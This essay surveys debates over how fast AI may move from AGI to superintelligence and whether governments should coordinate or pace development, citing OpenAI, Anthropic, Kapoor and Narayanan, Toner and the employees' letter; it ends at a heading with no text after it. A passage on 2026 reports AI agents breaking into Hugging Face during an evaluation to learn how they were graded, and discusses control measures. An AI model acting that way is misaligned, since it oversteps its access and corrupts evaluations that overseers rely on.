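# Gradual or government-coordinated transitions to AGI and superintelligence

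## What the choice is and why speed matters to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, in nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and examines how development might continue from there. Below, "the step" means the passage from AGI to superintelligence. The research literature mostly calls it "takeoff", and its pace "takeoff speed".

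The length of the transition matters because people can only correct mistakes that they have time to notice. If it takes many years, developers can release each generation of systems, see what goes wrong and fix it before the next, while legislatures, schools and employers adjust at roughly their usual pace. If it takes months, investigators may still be working on a fault in one model when a model two generations newer is already running. Many people conclude that governments would then have to coordinate who builds what, and when. But coordination takes a long time to set up and restrains a technology from which people expect large benefits, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast the transition happens, which nobody has yet observed. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it will take months or decades, and think that nobody can forecast this reliably today.

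### The two thresholds and the loop between them

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary. OpenAI uses "AGI" for systems that are generally smarter than humans. Genewein and colleagues set a lower threshold, median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, as current models are. They call a system superintelligent only if it reliably beats a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

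The time between AGI and superintelligence depends partly on how the two are defined. If AGI means an AI that matches the median human, and superintelligence means one that outperforms an entire research field, the transition may take years. The same course of events may include a transition of only months if AGI means an AI smarter than most people and superintelligence means the first one that beats every individual expert. Some disagreements about speed are therefore probably about where to set these thresholds.

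Most arguments for a short step rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A company has to find and train each human researcher, but once its AI is as good as its research staff, it can run as many copies as its computing hardware allows, and at higher speed. If the copies find a better training method, the next model is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats. The cycle could also stall. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers must still wait for experiments and new chips, that each improvement may take more resources than the last, and that the cycle needs tests good enough to tell a better system from one that exploits flaws in the test.

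Weak versions of the loop already exist. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, produce over three days' worth of research for each day of work by the company's human researchers. That is the company's own figure, and more output does not guarantee proportionally more progress. Still, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

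### How people have measured the speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic scale of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom cared about these categories because different responses are feasible in each.

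Behind the scale stands a simple model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first humans supply nearly all of the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point past which most of it comes from the system itself. Ordinary products are far from that point, as an example in the notes illustrates. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives almost no sooner.

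Past the crossover the arithmetic changes. Write *I* for the system's intelligence and suppose that the effort it supplies is proportional to *I*. What happens then depends on recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time.
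- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as *I* rises, the growth rate goes as *I* squared, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before it.

The last case is hyperbolic growth, which mathematically reaches infinity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to reach limits well before that. The model is useful mainly for identifying where people disagree, since "intelligence" has no agreed unit and nobody has measured recalcitrance near the human level.

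In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses economic output, which avoids having to measure intelligence. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output could double over four years and then double again in the fifth, and the takeoff would still count as slow. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval far outside modern experience.

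Growth has rarely been fast by this standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for periods in which world output doubled without having already doubled over an interval at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. One is 4000 to 3000 BC, and the other is 10,000 to 4000 BC, which includes the beginning of agriculture but has sparse records. Estimates of output for such remote periods are rough at best, but on these figures a fast takeoff would be the first in about five thousand years.

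*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that Christiano's test can classify gradual progress as a fast takeoff, because AI can improve steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to noticeably change total output. In a made-up example, AI starts at 1% of world output and quadruples every year while everything else stays constant. Total output then goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and 355. It more than doubles in the final year without a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout. Conversely, a system could become dangerous in a laboratory before it has any effect on output, in which case the economic figures would come too late to guide anyone.

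The researcher Tom Davidson instead measures takeoff in calendar time. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes his measure as the time it will take to get from AI that can automate 20% of jobs to AI at the fully human level. This is easier to picture than Bostrom's scale and less dependent on economic statistics than Christiano's test. However, his measure ends roughly where the step from AGI to superintelligence begins. A short takeoff in his sense suggests a short step afterwards, but the two are different quantities and easy to confuse.

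None of these scales fits a question about institutions well. Bostrom's "fast" is so short that no government could act during it, and his "moderate" covers both three months and nine years. Here a fast step means one that takes less time than institutions need to notice and respond, which is roughly months to a year or two. A slow step spreads over many years and leaves them time to respond to each generation of systems. Steps of three or four years fall in between, and whether they count as fast depends partly on how quickly the institutions can respond. A government that has already written its rules and trained its inspectors can cope with a shorter step than a government that has done neither.

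### Two things that are not speed

The question of when AGI will arrive, which researchers call "timelines", is separate from how quickly superintelligence will follow. AGI could arrive in 2028 and superintelligence twelve years later, or AGI could arrive in 2045 and superintelligence by the following spring. Evidence about one question is often evidence about the other, because quick progress in AI research today may shorten both the wait for AGI and the step from AGI to superintelligence.

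How long a takeoff lasts is also separate from whether progress comes in jumps. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff can still be short. Something that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year without any jumps. Progress could also come as three or four sudden breakthroughs with long plateaus between them and take twenty years in all.

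The usual terms obscure the difference between a gradual transition and a slow one. Many writers use "slow takeoff" for a gradual climb and "fast takeoff" for a sudden leap from well below human level. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the "slow" curve is higher at every point when both are drawn on the same graph, because a gradual climb means strong AI systems exist earlier. For rule-makers, a gradual climb is useful mainly because weaker versions of a dangerous ability would appear first, but this warning helps only if there is time to act on it.

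### Pace, access and authority

People debating the transition often treat pace, access and authority as a single choice. Pace is how quickly the strongest systems gain capability. Access is who may use them, and on what terms. Authority is who decides: each company, a single government, or several governments together. In 2023, OpenAI similarly listed governing AI systems, distributing their benefits and sharing access to them as separate questions.

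Developers can restrict access to a model to varying degrees. The most closed option is internal deployment, where a developer uses the model only inside the company. Controlled release gives a model, or its riskiest abilities, only to chosen users. The most open option is to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and change it, and a developer cannot take these back. None of these options determines the pace of development. A company could develop as fast as its hardware allows while keeping its best model for its own researchers and selling the public a weaker one. Outsiders might see little change from month to month, but recursive self-improvement would continue because it needs only internal deployment.

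OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper on the transition to superintelligence comes close to a mixture of this kind. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wants access to AI to be treated as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy and electricity. In *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a critical commentator interprets the paper as offering rapid progress at the frontier, narrow controls on the most capable systems and universal access to ordinary AI. That combination is coherent, and so is the opposite one, in which development is slow and everybody gets every finished model.

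Who has authority over AI development is also a separate question from how fast it proceeds. Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September 2026 for both a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. Companies would keep the decision under a voluntary slowdown, while mandatory rules would move part of it to the state. Government coordination covers any rules, agreements or joint projects by which states govern the pace or conduct of AI development across companies. It does not necessarily slow development, since a state that feared a rival could use a joint project to go faster. "Pacing" is the narrower idea of limiting how fast the strongest systems gain capability without stopping development.

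### The grid and the four positions

OpenAI put the date of AGI and the speed of the step together in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI could come soon or late, and the step that follows could be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. Each leaves a different amount of time for preparation:

| | Slow step | Fast step |
|---|---|---|
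| **AGI soon** | Little time before AGI, years to adjust after it | Little time before or after |
| **AGI late** | Time both before and after | Long preparation, then months in which to act |

Altman wrote that many at OpenAI considered "soon and slow" the safest of the four combinations, partly because they thought early AGI would make a slow step more likely. But he also expected that even a transition that starts slowly would go quickly in its final stages, and that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. A policy that suits the first years of a transition might therefore not suit its last.

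Different readings of this situation lead to four positions. Supporters of a gradual transition with wide access want developers to release each stronger system broadly, so that society can learn from it before the next one arrives. This practice is known as iterative deployment. Supporters of conditional coordination would keep ordinary rules while progress is manageable and bring governments together only if the step turns out to be fast. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposed something similar in 2025 for superintelligence that develops at unprecedented speed. Supporters of immediate government coordination answer that a fast step would leave no time to build the necessary institutions, so states must start before they know the speed. Opponents of government control over the pace think it would probably do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent, whether the step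 is fast or slow.

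## The case for a gradual transition with wide access

Supporters of a gradual transition argue that people are bad at predicting what a new technology will do. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult". If a society first met AGI as a finished product, it would have to get its laws, safeguards and habits right at the first attempt. Living with a series of weaker systems first would let it make its mistakes while they still do little harm.

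The argument for wide access is partly separate from the argument for a gradual transition, because a company could release its models gradually to only a few hundred chosen firms. It would learn something from them, but not much about how schoolchildren, fraudsters or small clinics use AI. OpenAI also expected broad use to bring better research, less concentrated power and "a broader set of people contributing new ideas".

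### The deployment loop

In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system, watches how people use it and where it fails, and fixes what it can. Laws and social norms adjust, and then the developer releases a stronger system and repeats the process.

Releasing an AI system exposes it to conditions that its testers did not foresee and so did not test. The magazine Prospect gives two examples from earlier kinds of AI. Hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in critical, real-world use, and self-driving cars have taken far longer to develop than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

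Developers also learn about users from wide access. When ChatGPT users lost the "personality" of GPT-4, many complained, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called such changes "a whole new switching cost", as the technology publisher O'Reilly reported. Accuracy tests would not have revealed that people were attached to a model's manner. Early failures can also serve as warnings. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Nobody was harmed, but the incident showed a large public that companies did not fully control their systems. If it takes a more frightening incident to make governments act, it would be better for that to happen years rather than months before superintelligence.

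The case for release is weaker when it comes to fixing problems. OpenAI points to its move from the first version of GPT-3 to the more obedient InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and says that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. It also plans to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models. But a developer could do much of this with internal deployment alone, so the argument for releasing models to everybody depends mainly on what outsiders discover and how they adapt.

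Almost all adaptation to AI happens outside the companies that develop it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) separates measures that change what AI can do from measures that prepare society for it, and defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. The early internet required similar adaptation. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers responded with automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. They could hardly have developed those defences before the attacks, because they did not know what the attackers would do.

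OpenAI's account is vague about the last stage, the decision to release again. The company said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, but it did not say what evidence would show such a shift. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. He thought firmer commitments, with stated triggers and responses, would make it harder for the company to change its criteria later.

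### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI restated the position, this time based on a new view of AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company no longer expected AI to become superhuman in one dramatic moment. It now described AGI as a continuous process of incremental improvement, and wanted to learn about safety from today's systems instead of planning for theoretical future ones. The Decoder added that this suits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

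In 2019 OpenAI temporarily withheld its language model GPT-2 and released only a smaller version, because it feared that people would use large models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. In 2025 it called this "outsized caution" and attributed it to its earlier view of AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution, given what people knew at the time.

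OpenAI and Brundage disagree about whether waiting is part of the method. In OpenAI's view, it held GPT-2 back because it had the wrong theory, and a developer with the right one would have released the model sooner. Brundage thinks a developer that releases a small version, looks for misuse and then releases more is following the method. His reading seems more natural. Even if GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, OpenAI could not have known that in advance, and a staged release lets a developer find out without giving up much.

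### Why early AGI might bring a slower step

Gradual releases are of limited use if capability itself jumps. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman gave a reason to expect smaller jumps if AGI comes soon, which is that there would be less of a "compute overhang". The term means unused computing hardware that lets capability rise suddenly once development resumes or somebody finds a better method. Filled out, partly along the lines of Alexander's guess at the company's reasoning, the argument runs as follows:

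1. Capability depends on methods and on hardware. Intensive research now uses up the easy improvements in method, so hardware becomes the limit.
2. Hardware grows slowly and in plain view. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to gather $1 billion for bigger ones.
3. If research slows while factories go on making chips, spare chips and undiscovered methods both accumulate. The first AGI could find those methods, run them on the spare chips and improve very quickly.
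4. Time with AGI in hand is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study dangerous abilities directly and legislators can see what they are regulating.
5. Developers should therefore press on now, and accept an earlier AGI in exchange for a longer step.

Suppose the available hardware doubles every year and developers train a new model each year on all of it, so each model gets twice the compute of the last. If governments forbid large training runs for four years while chip production continues, the first run after the ban can use sixteen times as much compute as the last run before it. This overhang turns four moderate increases into one large one. A ban that also covered chip production would avoid this. The risk of an overhang is therefore a reason against slowing research while hardware keeps growing, but a much weaker reason against slowing both.

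The companies' later spending on hardware is hard to reconcile with the argument. *The long road to a post-AI world*, an opinion piece in Arab News, cites a Federal Reserve report that puts debt issued for advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October 2026, five times the 2023 total. It also mentions an Ohio data centre leased by OpenAI, for which the chip maker Nvidia has disclosed $105 billion in contingent liabilities. Supporters can fairly answer that developers will be using these chips to train models and serve customers. But a developer can move chips from customers to research, and a better method would apply to all the chips at once. Supporters hoped that AGI would arrive while the world had little hardware for it to use, which seems less likely with every new data centre. A developer whose main concern was to keep the overhang small would be unlikely to build at this rate.

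Continuing to advance AI also leaves less time for research on controlling it, and Alexander tried to estimate how much less. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but after the advances of 2022 and early 2023 they expected it in 2031. Alexander thought this was something of an overreaction, but taken at face value, the new forecast cut the time left for that research from twenty years to eight. If hurrying makes the transition one year longer, it is justified only when that year is worth more than the twelve lost.

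A gradual transition might help safety research a good deal by giving researchers more time to study existing models. Extra time doesn't always help, since researchers in the 1970s could have learned almost nothing about controlling AGI from industrial robot arms. But the safety researchers Alexander spoke to in 2023 said they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models, and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation came out.

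The claim that a month during the step is worth more than a month before it also supports slowing down during the step, which is a more direct way to gain those months than hurrying now. Supporters of hurrying sometimes reply that a careful company must first build a lead, which it can then use to work on safety when the dangerous systems appear. But leads have not lasted long. Alexander pointed out that OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's advances.

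### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a different case for gradualism that doesn't depend on a view about hardware. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They use "normal" to describe how the technology spreads, and add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

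They argue that an ability developed in the laboratory must pass through several slow stages before it affects the economy. Somebody has to build a product around it, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators have to approve the result in fields such as medicine. They expect most fields to take decades to transform, however quickly the underlying models improve. This is why *At a glance*, an index of their essays, sums up one essay with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, AGI could arrive in a particular year without most people noticing a sudden change.

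Some data on AI's use and economic effects support these arguments. According to O'Reilly, Altman disclosed that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day, although these were stronger than the standard models. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, cited by Arab News, only 37% said AI contributed to their operating profits. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, who had recently seemed vulnerable to automation.

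Narayanan thinks that recursive self-improvement would also follow this pattern. That is harder to accept, because the figures above concern customers. An AI developer that uses its own models for research is a single organisation eager to adopt them, and it does not need to persuade a hospital or wait for a regulator. Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence that AI will affect most jobs gradually, but much weaker evidence that the step to superintelligence will be gradual.

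The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that attackers do not wait for a technology to spread. A criminal can use a new ability on the day it becomes available. For misuse, the paper relies on a separate argument that governments should strengthen the things people might attack instead of restricting who has the technology.

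They call the restrictive policy nonproliferation, after the regime that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. That regime was costly but somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no comparably scarce ingredient. The basic techniques are public, and by their estimate the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can obtain. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The next breakthrough in cheap training could still make these restrictions ineffective.

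Resilience spreads the defence over many points, so no single failure defeats it. For cyberattacks, this means giving schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies the AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already have. For biological attacks, it means intervening in the physical steps that follow any advice from a chatbot, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. Automated tools for finding software flaws offer a precedent. They have long outperformed unaided humans and have been free to download, and defenders gained the most from them, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

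This defence depends on competent and wide-ranging public investment, which governments have mostly not made. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and blame a policy process in which many agencies must cooperate and many parties can block a decision. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier. Until governments make the investment, the defence protects nobody, while wide access continues. Thompson, to whom their essay replies, also doubts that past technologies are a good guide, since AI acquires abilities that its developers did not foresee.

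### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* considers how much time defenders have. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that although the cost of having the best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

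A government can therefore find out who is closest to AGI by watching a small number of very large projects. Stopping novices from using AI to attack a power grid is much harder, because the level of capability they need is fixed and gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land.

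She proposes to use the interval before an ability becomes cheap, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that bad actors will soon have a particular ability, and ends when the ability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

Developers can give defenders more time by delaying wide availability or by forecasting dangers earlier. They can delay availability by keeping a new frontier model private for a time and letting open equivalents follow months or years later. They can forecast dangers earlier by testing early for specific ones, as some companies do in trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Suppose an open model follows the frontier by six months. Defenders have six months to prepare if testers recognise the danger only when the frontier model is finished, but they have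 twelve months, without any further restrictions, if testers foresee it six months earlier.

Toner thus supports wide access with qualifications. She opposes permanent restriction because she thinks it is ineffective and endangers freedom, but she values delay. She wants defenders to use the time for large, urgent projects such as retraining infrastructure operators, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She is not optimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves, because they have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with such machines.

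### What the incidents of 2026 changed

An incident in the summer of 2026 provided evidence on that second kind of danger. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which corrects some of their earlier views.

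They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before anyone outside uses it. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve in a single field such as hacking. The first correction applies well beyond their own theory, because any loop that begins with a model's release cannot catch earlier failures.

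On other points, they think events supported their view. Their central expectation, which they call the continuity hypothesis, implies in this case that troublesome behaviour becomes visible before it becomes catastrophic. The agents were still far from causing serious harm, they were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. Supporters of a gradual transition would hope for all of this. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can only count the incidents they find, and the published record would look much the same if some agents had hidden their traces well.

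Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also favour more investment in control, meaning security measures that contain an agent whatever its aims. They expect more from this than from further work on alignment, the attempt to give AI the right aims. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though more capable agents will need better ones. They even describe standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier". Although their position has moved, they have kept its core. They still want to address specific risks one by one, and they do not accept that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

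### The condition on pace

The position depends on society adapting to each release, and researchers learning from it, faster than capabilities grow. Alexander made this point against OpenAI in a 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay. A developer who really wanted society to adjust, he wrote, would release one AI, then wait until people had adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. In his view, nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. Releases have remained frequent. Zvi's *AI #195*, one issue of a weekly newsletter from November 2026, covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

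If a stronger model appears every six months, and schools, courts and security teams need eighteen months to adjust to each one, they will finish adjusting to one model just as its third successor comes out. This may be tolerable if the models are similar enough that one adjustment works for several, but not if each generation brings a new kind of danger.

The parts of the loop also run at very different speeds. A developer may correct a model's behaviour within days, while a hospital takes years to replace its computer systems and a legislature may take as long to pass a law. A company can therefore learn quickly from deployment while the institutions around it fall further behind. Toner's early forecasts would help, since institutions could begin to adapt before a release. Developers could also leave more time between releases, but this gives society time to catch up only if development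 slows as well. Otherwise, the next release will be a bigger jump.

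## The case for coordinating only if the step is fast

A developer that slows down to let society catch up may fall behind rivals that don't. Supporters of conditional coordination therefore want governments to limit the pace of every leading developer at once, but only if AI begins to improve faster than institutions can adapt. Until then, they accept most of the case for gradual release and wide access.

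Their argument has five premises:

1. Gradual release makes AI safer because people learn from each system before the next one arrives.
2. This learning takes months at least.
3. In a fast step, new generations arrive sooner than people can learn from the previous ones.
4. No company or country will slow down for long on its own.
5. Only governments can make all the leading developers slow down together.

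If this is true, gradual release stops working in a fast step unless governments control the pace. But this is no reason to avoid coordination during a slow step. To justify that, supporters must also claim that coordination does harm where it is unnecessary. In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They oppose such interventions altogether, but someone less sure about the speed can treat the same point as a reason to hold coordination in reserve.

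### How well the premises hold up

Learning from release cannot catch failures that happen before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so developers would need some earlier safeguards even in a slow step. The claim that learning takes months only has to hold for the slowest institutions that matter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree, and whom two hobbits must rouse before an army cuts down his forest. This is an analogy, and nobody has measured how long a society takes to absorb a generation of AI, but it would be surprising if courts and legislatures needed less than several months.

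A made-up example shows why a fast step would outrun them. Suppose society needs nine months to absorb each generation of AI and deals with one generation at a time. The backlog after a number of generations is then:

backlog = number of generations × (months to absorb one − months between them)

Six generations at six-month intervals arrive over 36 months but need 54 months of adjustment. At the end of the 36 months, society has adjusted to four of them and has 18 months of work left. At one-month intervals, all six arrive within six months, when society is still adjusting to the first and has 48 months of work left.

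The example also shows a problem with the conditional view. Even with six months between generations, society falls three months further behind each time, so no sharp line separates a speed that institutions can handle from one that they can't. And if successive models are similar enough that most lessons carry over, nine months is too high a figure and an 18-month backlog may never appear.

The claim that nobody will slow down alone comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everybody stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July, when their leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single company could risk slowing down alone.

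Later events showed that this premise was too strong. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Companies will evidently slow down alone for weeks. But a weaker version of the premise seems right, because a company clearing a backlog of 48 months alone would have to accept a delay several times as long as its lead.

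Whether companies *should* slow down alone is a separate question. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". His principle does not refute the premise, which only predicts how companies will behave, but it does make that prediction a poor excuse for a company that could choose to behave differently.

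Companies might also bind themselves by agreement. Amodei thinks some useful forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. A voluntary agreement also does not bind a company that refuses to join. He still wants companies to work on common standards while legislation proceeds, because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

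Governments can bind companies, but they may not want to. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes how the two most important governments responded when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each government can also bind only the developers within its reach. The premise therefore shows that company promises are not enough, but leaves open whether anything better is available.

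### From a capability threshold to a condition on speed

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, published an early version of this view in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate on such systems, and suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that includes many existing ones, or that everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

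They also expected the world to need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers deploy the resulting systems. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find such projects. Companies could start by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law.

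These proposals made coordination depend mainly on how powerful a system is rather than how fast capabilities advance. OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a capability threshold without licences or audits. A capability condition is easier to check because inspectors can test a single model, whereas they must compare several to judge speed. But nobody can enforce a yearly limit on capability without an agreed unit for measuring it.

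The three leaders rejected an outright stop. They wrote that more people were building AI every year and the cost was falling, so stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The same trends would make a yearly limit hard to enforce. Their best reply is that the limit would apply only to the largest projects, which are few and need so much hardware that they are hard to hide.

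By November 2025, OpenAI had made its case for close coordination with governments depend on how fast AI develops. Its *AI progress and recommendations* contrasted two schools of thought. The first regards AI as normal technology. If that is right, OpenAI argued, conventional policy should work, and most developers should face few rules beyond existing ones, and certainly not fifty different sets of state laws. The second holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen. In that case, OpenAI thought typical regulation would not do much, and it expected to work closely with the executive branch and related agencies of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

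OpenAI presumably preferred executive agencies because they can act faster than legislatures. It still wanted accountability to public institutions, but thought this might have to work differently than in the past. For both cases it recommended shared safety principles among the leading companies, regular measurement of AI's effects, and an effort to build resilience like the one that produced the field of cybersecurity. It also said that perhaps the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement, and hoped safety research would inform this decision. The post doesn't include a test for telling which school is right while there is still time to act.

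### The employees' letter

In June 2026, Scientific American reported, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development. The proposal was loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles and gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think it was a genuine call to slow down and believed that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

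In July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. Signatories included Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They thought society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

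The open letter from frontier lab employees was a request to prepare. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories did not ask anyone to change the pace of development yet. Preparing early helps with the most obvious weakness of the conditional position, which is that a government that waits for proof of a fast step may have no time left to build anything. Inspectors can learn to verify a slowdown, and diplomats can draft an agreement, years before anybody decides to slow down. Preparation also sacrifices much less than a slowdown would if the step turns out to be slow.

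The signatories' personal comments show how much disagreement the wording allowed. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would make a *possible* need for coordination common knowledge. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind came closest to the conditional argument, since he wanted to build the tools before anyone needs them and use them on the riskiest capabilities.

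Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that significantly increase the consequences of misuse and misalignment. If he is right, the condition for coordinating is already nearly met. The letter therefore united people who want a slowdown now with people who want only the ability to slow down, and its many signatures are better evidence of support for having that ability than for using it now.

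### Amodei's argument that the time has come

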